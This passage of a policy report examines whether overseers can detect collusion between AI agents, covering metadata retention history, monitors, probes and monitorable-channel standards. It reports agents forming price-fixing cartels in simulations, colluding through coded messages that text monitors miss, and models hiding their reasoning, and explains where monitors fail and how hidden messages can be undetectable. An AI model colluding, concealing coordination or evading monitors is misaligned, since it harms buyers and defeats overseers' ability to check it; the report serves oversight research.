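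The NSA didn't reliably keep to the rules. Court records released in 2013 show that in early 2009 it was checking incoming records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. The judge found that the privacy protections had been violated so often that they had never worked effectively. The authorised overseer itself, rather than a foreign hacker, had used the records in ways the court had forbidden, and the court had depended on the NSA to report such misuse.

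Courts and reviewers also doubted the programme's legal basis and its results. Donohue argues that the programme violated Section 215 and raised serious constitutional problems. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress then ended bulk collection and left the records with the carriers, but the NSA could still request records within two hops of a suspect.

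Under the new arrangement, the NSA still received about 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from searches that began with 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted years of records because carriers had sent some that it had no right to receive, and it soon stopped using the system. The oversight board later reported that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information that the FBI didn't already have.

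These results show that a nearly complete graph of contacts can produce few useful leads, but they don't show that metadata is useless. Terrorist plots are very rare, and the FBI had other ways to find suspects. Investigators who already have a suspect may benefit much more from metadata. Landau cites the Italian authorities, who used phone records to link the CIA to the kidnapping of a cleric.

European evidence on the effectiveness of metadata retention is also thin. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that police questioned for a 2020 study couldn't give reliable figures on how often retained metadata had decided a case. A 2026 study of 11 countries did find that crime fell a year or more after governments introduced retention. The fall seemed to come from deterrence rather than more arrests, because people believed someone might be watching.

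The Commission is nonetheless considering a new retention law. It had planned to finish an impact assessment by March 2026 and perhaps propose a law by June, but EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, noted in July that the results were still unpublished. At least one influential member state has reservations. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* reports that the plans could cover messaging apps and virtual private networks, including services designed to keep no logs. A mixnet operator would have a similar problem, because the data it already has would reveal little if retained, and requiring it to create the communication graph would defeat the purpose of the network.

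In a non-binding opinion of September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, proposed that governments could require general retention of traffic and location data if companies kept the different categories strictly apart throughout the retention period. The court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) explains that this separation should prevent anyone from combining the categories to draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. Szpunar found that Belgium's retention law fails this test. His condition would be hard to meet with a communication graph, which is useful because it combines sender, receiver and time.

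### How much of this applies to agents

The debates over Clipper, iCloud and phone records were about human communications. Two of the comparisons with agents come from writers on agents. CPO Magazine says that agents have no privacy of their own, and Dangol says that no single party can be trusted with the whole communication graph. The other comparisons below are this report's own, and nobody has tested them on a working system of agent oversight.

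The strongest reason to treat agents differently is that their deployers can log their messages at source. A person's private thoughts and conversations have no such record, so the police turned to the phone network. With agents, a regulator could require deployers to keep plain-text logs without asking anyone to weaken the encryption or add a silent participant. Most of the premise about complexity would then no longer apply, but the premise about targets still would, because the logs are worth stealing, as the API keys in Moltbook's exposed database showed.

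Regulators could also require agents to run on approved software that keeps such logs. Requiring people to carry an approved phone would be a severe intrusion, but firms already accept rules about the software they use in regulated work. Clipper was voluntary and failed, so a voluntary version of this requirement might fail too. A compulsory version could bind a bank or an online marketplace, because regulators can locate it and revoke its licence. It would be much harder to enforce against someone running a downloaded model at home, who may be the person an overseer most wants to watch.

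Agents have no recognised right to communicate privately, but their principals do. European courts ask whether metadata allows precise conclusions about someone's private life. Zhang and colleagues inferred people's occupations, which suggests that records of consumers' agents would face the same legal limits as phone records. Monitoring is easier to justify when two companies' purchasing agents are negotiating over steel, although those companies still have trade secrets to protect.

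A hop limit would probably narrow a search even less among agents. If a payment agent serves a million customers, a two-hop search starting from any one of them includes all the others. An overseer could exclude such hubs from the search, but would then miss collusion that passes through them.

The risk from a central record depends partly on what it replaces. Suppose 1,000 owners each keep their own logs, and any store of records has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. Thieves could learn of a contact between two owners by breaking into either one's log, so the chance of exposure is $1 - 0.98^2$, or about 4%. If the only record were a central one with the same security, the chance would be 2%. Any given contact is therefore less likely to be exposed with a central record, but a breach of that record exposes every contact at once, whereas breaches of separate logs expose about 20 owners'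 contacts in an average year.

A regulator would probably keep the central record in addition to the owners' logs, which would raise the chance for each contact to about 6%. The central store would also attract more capable attackers, though a regulator might guard it better than a small firm could. It is clearer what a thief could do with agent records than with most phone records, since Dangol's front-running test gives one example. Like the wiretap systems that Salt Typhoon reached, the central store might also reveal whom the overseers suspect.

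The dispute over jurisdiction would probably return quickly, since a task can pass between agents in several countries within seconds. If Britain required a complete record of every task that involved a British agent, it would also collect the contacts of American and German firms. Those firms' governments might object, as the US government did over Apple, or demand copies.

Some of these risks shrink if overseers ask for records only when they have a suspect. European police can already use a "quick freeze", an order that makes a company preserve data it holds for its own purposes. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that civil-liberties groups prefer this to general retention, while governments complain that companies often don't have the data investigators need. An equivalent order to an agent's deployer would create no central record, and cryptographic searches under warrant might further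 limit what the overseer sees. But someone has to suspect the agents first, and an order to preserve logs can't recover a conversation that two colluding sellers chose not to log.

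## Can collusion be detected without seeing who talks to whom?

An order to preserve logs helps only an overseer who already suspects someone. Overseers could base that suspicion on what agents write, whom they contact, what results they produce, or what happens inside their models. Of these, a mixnet hides only whom the agents contact.

| Evidence | What the overseer needs | What a mixnet changes |
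|---|---|---|
| Message content | Readable text, from an endpoint or a relay that can decrypt it | Endpoints still have the text |
| Communication graph | Lasting identifiers and a view of many links | The overseer loses it, except for contacts that endpoints report |
| Outcomes, such as prices and bids | Market or task records, and a benchmark for normal results | Nothing |
| Internal states of models | Access to the models while they run | Nothing |

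An overseer can therefore look for collusion without the graph. How much it would find depends on the kind of collusion, and each kind of evidence has worked well in some published tests and poorly in others.

### What agents write

Agents that collude in tests often do so in plain language, and they propose more than price floors. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* quotes a seller's agent asking its rivals to price above it in one round and promising to rotate in the next.

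Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives agents much longer to develop such schemes. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, handling its stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs also makes agents compete with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices once they learned they would share a busy street. They were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

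The emails plainly show an attempt to form a cartel, but the prices don't, because a seller that undercuts its rivals by a cent looks like an ordinary competitor. This was not an isolated result. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Futurism describes an earlier contest in which Claude organised a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

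A monitor can also use messages to distinguish markets that end up at the same price. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two simulations in which agents settled on a price of 15. In one, they agreed on it in the first turn and talked about avoiding price wars. In the other, three agents had all reached 15 by the tenth turn, and each explained its price as a way to earn more while staying competitive.

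But reading messages works much less well when the agents disguise them. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested this with simulated blackjack. In 20 games, two of the four players used a privately agreed code in ordinary table talk, and in another 20 everyone played honestly. A language model then read the talk and judged whether anything was suspicious.

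| Model reading the messages | What the researchers gave it | Collusive games caught (of 20) | Honest games wrongly flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | A general instruction | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A general instruction | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of a different kind of collusion | 11 | 0 |
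| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description and examples of the same kind of collusion | 20 | 0 |

The stronger model succeeded completely only when it had seen examples of the same kind of scheme, which an overseer won't have if the scheme is new. With a general instruction, it flagged every game, so its perfect catch rate didn't show that it could tell collusion from honest play.

### Contacts and message rates

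To find unusual contacts, an overseer first needs a record of normal ones. It could count the messages that each pair of agents exchanges in a day, and work out the pair's usual average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It would then score each new day's count $x$ by how far it departs from the baseline:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If two agents average 20 messages a day with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 45 messages is 5 standard deviations above their average. The overseer could keep similar baselines for how many new contacts an agent makes or how often a group of agents talk only to each other.

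Suppose it investigates every score above 3. If the counts follow a normal distribution, 10,000 honest pairs will produce about 13 false alarms a day, which a small team could handle. Real traffic would probably produce many more, because an agent's contacts change whenever its owner gives it a new kind of job, and new workflows are much harder to identify from metadata than recurring ones.

Collusion may also require very little traffic. If two sellers already message each other often, one more short message a day would hardly change their total. Fable 5 was easier to notice because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but high volume doesn't prove collusion. Andon Labs needed the contents of the emails to establish that Fable 5 also coordinated at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate, after adjusting for total email.

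*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring system from researchers at Visa and George Mason University, combines the graph with much richer information. Agents and tools are the graph's nodes, and messages and tool calls are its edges. The researchers first map every route that the agent system's design allows, then record the routes that agents actually take. The monitor, itself a language model, checks whether each agent is keeping to its role and whether each exchange looks legitimate. It can also follow a chain of exchanges to find a failure that is no single agent's fault.

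He and colleagues tried this on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent system. They report detecting unauthorised tool use, manipulated prompts and collusion between agents. However, each edge in their graph includes the message text, any tool inputs and the agent's reasoning, and the monitor has privileged access to all of it. The results therefore don't show that an overseer could detect collusion from contacts alone. Two case studies also can't establish how often the method would raise false alarms elsewhere.

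One part of the method, comparing actual routes with the system's design, would work without any content. It could flag contact between agents that should have none, as in the 2026 incident at OpenAI. But agents from independent firms have no common design to check against.

### Prices, bids and finished work

Competition authorities have long had to look for cartels whose meetings they couldn't observe. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the statistical screens these authorities use. Electricity regulators look for prices that bunch together and for generators that hold back capacity in a coordinated way. Procurement authorities look at how bids are spread and whether firms take turns to win. Investigators then look more closely at anything a screen flags.

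A simple screen divides the standard deviation of the bids, $s$, by their average, $\bar{b}$:

$$CV = \frac{s}{\bar{b}}.$$

Suppose five firms bid 100, 104, 109, 115 and 122 for a contract. The average bid is 110, and the standard deviation is about 8% of that. If they bid 118, 119, 120, 121 and 122, the standard deviation is only 1.3% of the average. The second set looks more like bids from firms that have agreed who should win, with the losers bidding just above the winner. But firms with the same costs might also submit similar bids, so this screen can only give investigators a reason to look.

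Coordination can be clearly visible in prices. *Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition* (2025) examines a cartel of Chilean pharmacy chains using the prices of 222 drugs, and identifies 363 coordination events. One chain, Salcobrand, led 68% of them. The price of sildenafil drifted down through mid-2007, then jumped within one week in early December. An observer can tell from prices alone who moved first and when. The prices also show 35 attempts in the weeks before the cartel took hold, most of which failed. Still, it is easier to find these patterns in a known cartel than to discover an unknown one.

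A long-lived cartel can also corrupt the benchmark. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) describes Swiss construction firms that prepared their own bids before each meeting and then adjusted them together. While the cartel lasted, its bids matched or exceeded the official engineers' estimates. After it collapsed in 2005, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below the estimates. The engineers had come to treat cartel prices as normal, so comparing bids with their estimates would have revealed almost nothing until the cartel ended. Agents that colluded from the day a market opened could have the same effect, because there would be no competitive period to compare with.

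If agents coordinate without communicating, outcomes are the only external evidence. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation by Calvano and co-authors in which pricing algorithms learned, by trial and error, to charge more than competitors normally would. The algorithms exchanged no messages, so an overseer who saw all their traffic would have found no sign of collusion in it.

Language models seem to do this less reliably. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reproduced an earlier experiment with language-model pricing agents. Two sessions settled at cartel-like prices and one above the monopoly price, which is the most profitable price for a seller with no rivals. But two others settled at low prices, two still had falling prices after 100 periods, and one ended with the sellers charging different prices. A screen would have to distinguish the high-priced sessions from markets where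 costs had risen.

### When messages and results disagree

In a real market, nobody knows exactly what prices would have been without collusion. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving agents tasks whose best result could be calculated or approximated. The agents shared out software jobs, scheduled meetings, or moved patients and supplies around hospitals. They discussed the task before choosing their actions.

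The audit measures regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best one available. Let $F_n$ be the score on the task that the designer intended, $\mathbf{x}^*$ the best set of choices, $\mathbf{x}_S$ the choices of a group $S$, and $\mathbf{x}_{-S}$ everyone else's. The group is collusive to degree $\Delta$ if

$$F_n(\mathbf{x}^*) - F_n(\mathbf{x}_S, \mathbf{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta.$$

A poor score could also come from incompetence, so Nakamura and colleagues compare the group's losses with everyone else's. They calculate how much better each agent could have done given the others' choices, then subtract the group's average shortfall from the average for the other agents. If the group's members fall 1 point short of their best options on average and the other agents fall 4 points short, the group has an advantage of 3 points.

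They then tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. A language model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. Scores were on average 0.51 higher than in runs without the channel, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce.

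Private channels therefore changed what agents said more reliably than what they did. A larger test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant advantage, but the researchers had chosen that model because its first result was high. They also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Even then, agents often planned to collude but went on to make ordinary choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In such cases, an overseer who only read messages would raise an alarm although nobody had lost anything, while one who only checked results would miss an attempt that might succeed next time.

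Collusion can also succeed without showing up in overall results. In the hospital test, some coalitions gained at the other agents' expense while the system's total score stayed close to normal. These coalitions included the agent that controlled the supplies, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend watching such powerful agents more closely. But to catch a coalition, an overseer has to compare its members with everyone else, and the audit assumes the overseer already knows who the members are.

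That assumption causes problems in a large market. Six agents form only 15 possible pairs, but 1,000 agents form 499,500. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest pairs, it will produce about 5,000 false alarms. A communication graph could narrow the search to pairs that have been in contact. This may be its best use in detecting collusion, and an overseer would lose it if a mixnet hid the graph.

### What happens inside the models

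Rose and colleagues looked for collusion in the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that turns one agent's activations into a score for how much the agent resembles a colluder. If $\mathbf{z}_j$ is the set of activations for agent $j$ and $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction that best separates colluders from honest agents in the training data, the score is

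$$s_j = \mathbf{z}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}.$$

Several ways of combining the agents' scores were tried. One takes the highest score in the group. When two of four agents may be colluding, another subtracts the average of the two lower scores from the average of the two higher scores. With scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first method gives 3.0 and the second gives 2.5.

The researchers trained the probes on committee decisions from their benchmark, NARCBench. In each of its 50 scenarios, four agents discuss a choice, such as which patient should receive a liver transplant. The scenarios were run both with and without two colluders, who had secret instructions to push for a particular option. The researchers then tested the probes, with no further training, on the blackjack games and six other kinds of work, including code review, stock analysis and news reporting.

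They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the blackjack games, where most of the text monitors had failed, the best method scored at least 0.99 for each of the four models tested. On the other six kinds of work, the best average ranged from 0.72 for the smallest model to 0.93 for the largest.

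The best method's scores overstate how well an overseer could expect to do, because an overseer has to choose a method before knowing which will work best. On the smallest model's blackjack games, one method scored 0.99 and another scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Rose and colleagues argue that no method is likely to be best in every case, since the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly collusion affects their activations.

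An overseer also has to limit false alarms. On the six other kinds of work, the best method for the largest model, a probe, caught only 38% of collusive runs when allowed to flag 1% of honest ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 runs are collusive. The probe would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag 999 honest runs. Fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct, which might be good enough to decide which runs to examine further, but not to punish anyone.

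The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such test, pairs of agents reviewed each other's work and sometimes approved it without enough information to check it. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. Reading the agents' explanations would have helped even less, because only 2 of the 229 rounds labelled as collusive contained a stated intention to coordinate. Rose and colleagues aren't sure the agents were deliberately colluding in the other 227. Some may just have shown poor judgement, in which case the probes may have had no collusion to detect.

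### Harmful traffic that looks harmless

All four kinds of evidence face the same mathematical limit. Let $P_0$ describe how likely each possible set of observations is when agents cooperate honestly, and let $P_1$ describe the same thing when they collude. For any rule that an overseer uses to raise an alarm,

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{collusion}) - \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no collusion}) \le d(P_0, P_1),$$

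where $d$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ give to any event. If $d$ is 0.05 and the overseer accepts 1% false alarms, it can catch at most 6% of collusion. If $d$ is zero, it will flag colluders exactly as often as honest agents.

Cryptographers have shown that hidden messages can, under some conditions, be indistinguishable from ordinary text. Under those conditions, even an overseer who reads every message and sees who talks to whom can't detect the hidden ones, however good its software is. Rose and colleagues therefore warn that overseers can't assume collusion is always detectable in practice.

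This result applies to what the overseer observes, and more evidence can only raise the limit. Two sellers might disguise their messages perfectly, but if their agreement raises prices, buyers still pay more. Collusion that harms a third party has to change something outside the conversation. That change may be too small or rare to stand out, though. For example, a leaked business secret might lead to a single well-timed trade.

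### How far this weakens the case for mass visibility

If skilled colluders can hide their coordination in traffic that overseers can see, then recording everyone's traffic exposes every honest principal and still misses the agents that overseers probably fear most. This is a good argument against relying on mass recording, but recording could still catch agents like those in Vending-Bench, which made no effort to disguise their cartels.

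Nakamura and colleagues also found that inspection can disrupt collusion. They told pairs of agents to pursue their own reward, and had a monitor read the pair's private channel and report any coordination to the whole team. The pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor needed access only to the one suspicious channel. In another test, colluding agents spread a false claim about a colleague's availability, and 8 of 40 agents believed it. When everyone could see the colleague's true availability, none believed it, and this measure involved no monitoring of messages.

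An overseer could therefore check market outcomes first and ask for messages only when something looks wrong. If 10 of 10,000 markets contained a cartel, and a price screen caught 60% of cartels and wrongly flagged 5% of honest markets, the overseer would ask for logs from about 506 markets and miss four cartels. Reading the messages in all 10,000 markets might catch some of those four, but the overseer would have to inspect nearly 20 times as many markets.

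This approach depends on the logs still existing when the overseer requests them. It also works much better for prices, which many people can see, than for leaked information or sabotage. When outcomes are hard to measure, an overseer has a stronger reason to want to see who talks to whom, if only to know whose logs to request.

### Watching agents at source

A developer that runs all the agents can combine every kind of evidence, even if the agents communicate through a mixnet. It can read their messages and written reasoning, and attach probes to their models. Rose and colleagues suggest that firms could use their method on their own teams of agents, and that companies selling access to closed models could use it on behalf of customers who can't inspect the models' internals.

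Agents' private notes can also help detect collusion. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, the researchers read the plans that pricing agents had written for themselves. Nine of 16 plans from GPT-5.2 contained a rule to match a rival's lower price, at least within some range, as did 3 of 12 from a short-sighted control version of the same model. Such a rule might help keep a cartel together or might be ordinary competition, so even a clear statement of strategy doesn't settle whether agents are colluding.

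Written reasoning may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Probes are an obvious candidate, but their weak results on uninstructed collusion suggest they aren't ready.

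Monitoring at source is also much harder when agents have different owners. If two competing sellers both use models on the same company's servers, that company can see both sides of their agents' conversation, even if a mixnet hides the connection between them. To detect collusion this way, the company would have to link the two accounts, which would make it a central observer. If the sellers use different companies' servers, or run downloaded models on their own machines, no developer sees the whole exchange, and an outside overseer without the logs can examine only the prices.

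## Agent channels built to be monitored

Overseers would have more evidence than prices alone if agents used a monitorable channel, which is designed to let an authorised overseer inspect part of the traffic. Little of the infrastructure for such channels exists between agents with independent owners, but researchers, standards engineers and one government have published proposals for it.

### Channels, identifiers and a responsible party

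Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the broadest set of proposals in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They argue that training helps agents behave well, as it does drivers, but that roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. The equivalents for agents would be external systems that shape what an agent can do and record who is responsible.

An agent channel separates agents' traffic from everyone else's when they use an existing digital service, such as a booking site. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, the site could close the agent channel and keep serving people. It could also keep separate records of what agents buy. But the channel covers only agents' dealings with services, so it would not record two airlines' agents discussing a fare with each other. Chan and colleagues treat messages between agents as a different problem, and they leave open how to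 ensure that those messages contain no hidden communication.

Services could attract agents to the channel with faster responses and higher usage limits. In 2025, agents also had another reason to use the channel, because they had trouble with websites made for people. Chan and colleagues warned that agents might soon improve enough to remove this reason.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin expects separate channels to require large-scale re-engineering of communications networks. That is plausible for dedicated equipment, but Chan and colleagues also allow for a simple software interface, which would need much less work. Another of their options, a reserved block of internet addresses, would reduce privacy because any internet provider could recognise agent traffic from the address alone.

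Chan and colleagues would also give each running copy of an agent its own identifier. If an agent split a harmful job among several sub-agents, their identifiers could link them back to that agent. An ordinary login token can't do this, because it works at only one service. Unlinkability is meant to remove this kind of link, and Chan and colleagues accept that the link creates a danger, because attackers could learn from a leaked log of identifiers which agents are valuable and which services they use.

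A further system would verify the identity of a person or company and attach it to an agent, so that someone is answerable for the agent. The name needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Counterparties might learn only that a real person is responsible. This protects the owner from the counterparty, but it creates another store of secrets that attackers could target. Chan and colleagues also worry about whistleblowers and people at risk of harassment, and conclude that some uses of agents shouldn't require an identity.

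Finally, they want agents and people to be able to report incidents. Reporting matters most for agents that run on their owners' computers, where no intermediary can monitor them. A report may be useless if the agent was anonymous, and attackers could flood the system with convincing false reports. Buyers also couldn't report a price-fixing conversation they never saw.

### Companies that agents still depend on

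In a private agent network, no single owner could impose any of this. Overseers could instead turn to the companies that most agents still need. A model provider has the text its models receive and produce, a cloud host has records of the programs it runs and their connections, and a payment company knows who paid whom. An identity-checking service may know which person opened an account. None of them sees everything, but an investigator with a suspect could combine their records.

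Another advantage of these records is that they don't depend on an agent's account of itself or on another model's judgement of what a message means. For example, they show whether a payment cleared. If two supposedly independent sellers' agents draw on the same account, that is useful evidence even if nobody can read their messages.

Payments can also reveal part of the communication graph that a mixnet hides. For example, an outsider could count the 15 customers of the agent wallet described earlier because the payments were on a public blockchain. But agents can fix prices without paying each other.

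Owners can avoid some of these companies by running a downloaded model on their own hardware. More owners will be able to do this as open models improve and computing gets cheaper, which is an argument for building oversight around these companies soon. Payment companies are harder to avoid for an agent that trades with ordinary businesses.

Another proposal is to make monitorable channels a selling point. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent made the mistake, and so can't easily get a refund. Many customers might choose a service that kept such records. AgentDM already advertises the ability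 to watch agents in Slack.

This demand comes from owners who fear being harmed themselves. A seller whose agent is fixing prices benefits from having no records, so the market is likely to provide the least monitoring where outsiders most need it. Chan and colleagues also doubt that companies will offer enough oversight on their own, because some controls would reduce their revenue.

### Official guidance and draft standards

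*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) is a non-binding framework for thinking about these problems. The Australian AI Safety Institute commissioned it from Gradient Institute and released it in August as its first publication. The framework sorts systems of agents by how much governance their owners share.

An organisation that runs every agent can inspect them all. If several organisations put agents into a shared environment, they could agree on common rules and infrastructure, as countries do for international flights. Each member would monitor its own agents' messages, reasoning and actions, and share relevant data. Someone could then look for synchronised price changes across the group and trigger a circuit breaker, an automatic halt. This would cover the case of two competing sellers if both had joined and reported honestly. An independent body would probably have to hold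 the data, because competitors could use each other's pricing records to collude.

The Australian AI Safety Institute outlines two options for open environments, where agents have no common authority. An organisation can restrict its agent to narrow goals and a few tools, or it can let a more capable agent deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely established.

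Such systems would have to withstand Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many. The institute suggests limiting each person to one root credential, linking all the identities that belong to one principal, and searching metadata for clusters of fake identities. Metadata privacy would weaken the search for clusters most, because only that defence requires broad data on which agents contact each other.

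Engineers are also drafting technical standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, would give every agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists. The authors work at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. They would require tamper-evident logs that record at least:

- the agent, and any person or system it acts for
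- the resource it wanted, the action it requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time, and a number that connects the entry to the rest of the task
- any assessment of risk that affected the decision, and any later withdrawal of access

Operators should be able to use these logs to reconstruct a whole task across several services. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own version. The approach therefore has more standing than an individual proposal, but it is not yet a standard.

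The draft asks deployers to use short-lived access tokens that work for only one recipient, which makes an agent's activities harder to connect. But the logs contain a stable identifier, which makes those activities easier to connect for anyone who can combine the logs. A mixnet could still hide the traffic from outsiders, but the combined logs would link the agent to the services it uses.

Kühlewind and Birkholz deal with this problem more directly. In their design, each party records its own actions, and a shared trace number travels with the task. When the planning agent in the route example contacts the vendor's agent, and that agent contacts a mapping service, all three add the number to their records. Each record also refers to the event before it, so an auditor can later put the records in order.

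The trace number would also reveal a good deal to everyone who received it. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the information sent with a task can expose its earlier participants, rough size and structure. They suggest encrypting the trace number so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or using a different identifier for each service. A firm could also replace the list of earlier participants with an opaque code before a request leaves its network, and keep the only key.

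With the last option, the vendor's records might list only "X" as the source of the job. An auditor investigating the vendor would have to ask the planner's firm who X was. Nobody would hold the whole communication graph, but an auditor could still follow a single task from firm to firm. Of the drafts discussed here, this one comes closest to reconciling monitoring with metadata privacy.

The parties could also register a cryptographic fingerprint of each record in an append-only log, so that any later change to the record could be detected. But the fingerprint would still reveal that something had happened around that time. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. Their draft has no formal standing at the IETF.

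*Agent Networks Framework* (Zhou, 2025) proposes that a network operator's server authenticate both agents and carry their messages. The server could also block an agent or let an overseer monitor the conversation. The draft covers only agents within one operator's network, and it allows them to contact each other directly, in which case none of their traffic would pass through the server. The draft expired in April 2026.

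| Proposal | Who would see what | Who could refuse | Metadata privacy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent channel at a service | The service sees what agents do there | Agents that can pass as people | Other contacts stay hidden, but special addresses would mark the traffic as an agent's |
| Agent identifier with a name held in reserve | Counterparties see the identifier, and an intermediary knows the owner | Agents whose counterparties don't insist on one | Counterparties can link an agent's visits and pool their records |
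| Cloud, model and payment records | Each company sees its own part | Owners with their own models and hardware, except when they need payments | Most contacts stay hidden from any one company, but payments expose some |
| Shared monitoring by agreement | The body in charge sees the data that members share | Firms that don't join | Little from that body, but full privacy from outsiders is possible |
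| Stable identifiers and logs (Kasselman and colleagues) | Each service sees its own log, and operators can reconstruct tasks | Anyone who doesn't adopt the standard | Little among the services involved |
| Linked records (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | An auditor can follow a task, with each firm's help | A service that doesn't record | Most of it, if firms use opaque codes |
| Operator's server (Zhou) | The operator sees every contact it carries, and content where it acts as a monitoring proxy | Agents that connect directly | None from the operator |

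### Will agents with something to hide go elsewhere?

Anyone can refuse to take part in any of these schemes, and the agents that overseers most want to see have the most reason to refuse. Chan and colleagues respond that counterparties can refuse to deal with those agents. A certification system could warn an agent against dealing with another that lacks certain safeguards, as browsers warn people about websites without encryption. This is an argument about incentives, and they did not test it on real agents.

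Simple arithmetic shows when it might work. Suppose a seller makes a profit $m$ from an honest customer and loses $L$ to a fraudulent one. If a fraction $q$ of unidentified agents are fraudulent, it pays to refuse them all when

$$qL > (1-q)m.$$

If a seller earns \$2 from each honest agent and loses \$50 to each fraudulent one, it should refuse unidentified agents once more than about 3.8% of them are fraudulent. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 agents are fraudulent and none has an identifier. The fraud rate is 1%, so the seller accepts everyone. But if 900 of the honest agents get identifiers, only 100 unidentified agents remain, and 10% of those are fraudulent. The seller now has reason to refuse them, which pushes the other 90 honest agents to identify themselves too.

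Sellers could therefore quickly begin refusing agents without identifiers once enough agents had them. Before then, sellers who required identifiers would lose honest customers, and agents would gain little by having one. A bank might require them from the start because it has a lot to lose from fraud and often has a legal duty to identify its customers, while a service that sells weather forecasts for a fraction of a cent probably never would.

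The example also assumes that fraudulent agents can't get identifiers. Chan and colleagues cite the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. If all 10 fraudulent agents in the example got identifiers, a seller who refused unidentified agents would turn away 90 honest customers and no fraudsters. Identifiers would still help if they led to a real owner whom a victim could sue.

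A seller also has to know it is dealing with an agent. Chan and colleagues point out that a service that also accepts ordinary software can't easily demand agent identifiers, because ordinary software doesn't have them. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from machines, are unreliable.

Refusal is least effective against collusion, because colluding agents would not refuse to talk to each other. Two sellers' agents could identify themselves properly in a marketplace and then agree on prices through a private channel. An overseer who noticed suspicious prices would still know who owned the agents and whose records to demand. That would help much more against one operator running many agents under false names than against two known firms that had kept no record of their agreement.

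### Good standing without a log of contacts

A counterparty that refuses unknown agents may only need to know that an agent is authorised or has a good record, not which agent it is. Dangol proposes replacing A2A's logins with an unlinkable credential that would prove only that authorisation or good record. The credential follows the style of Privacy Pass, which lets someone earn a token in one place and use it in another without anyone being able to connect the two events.

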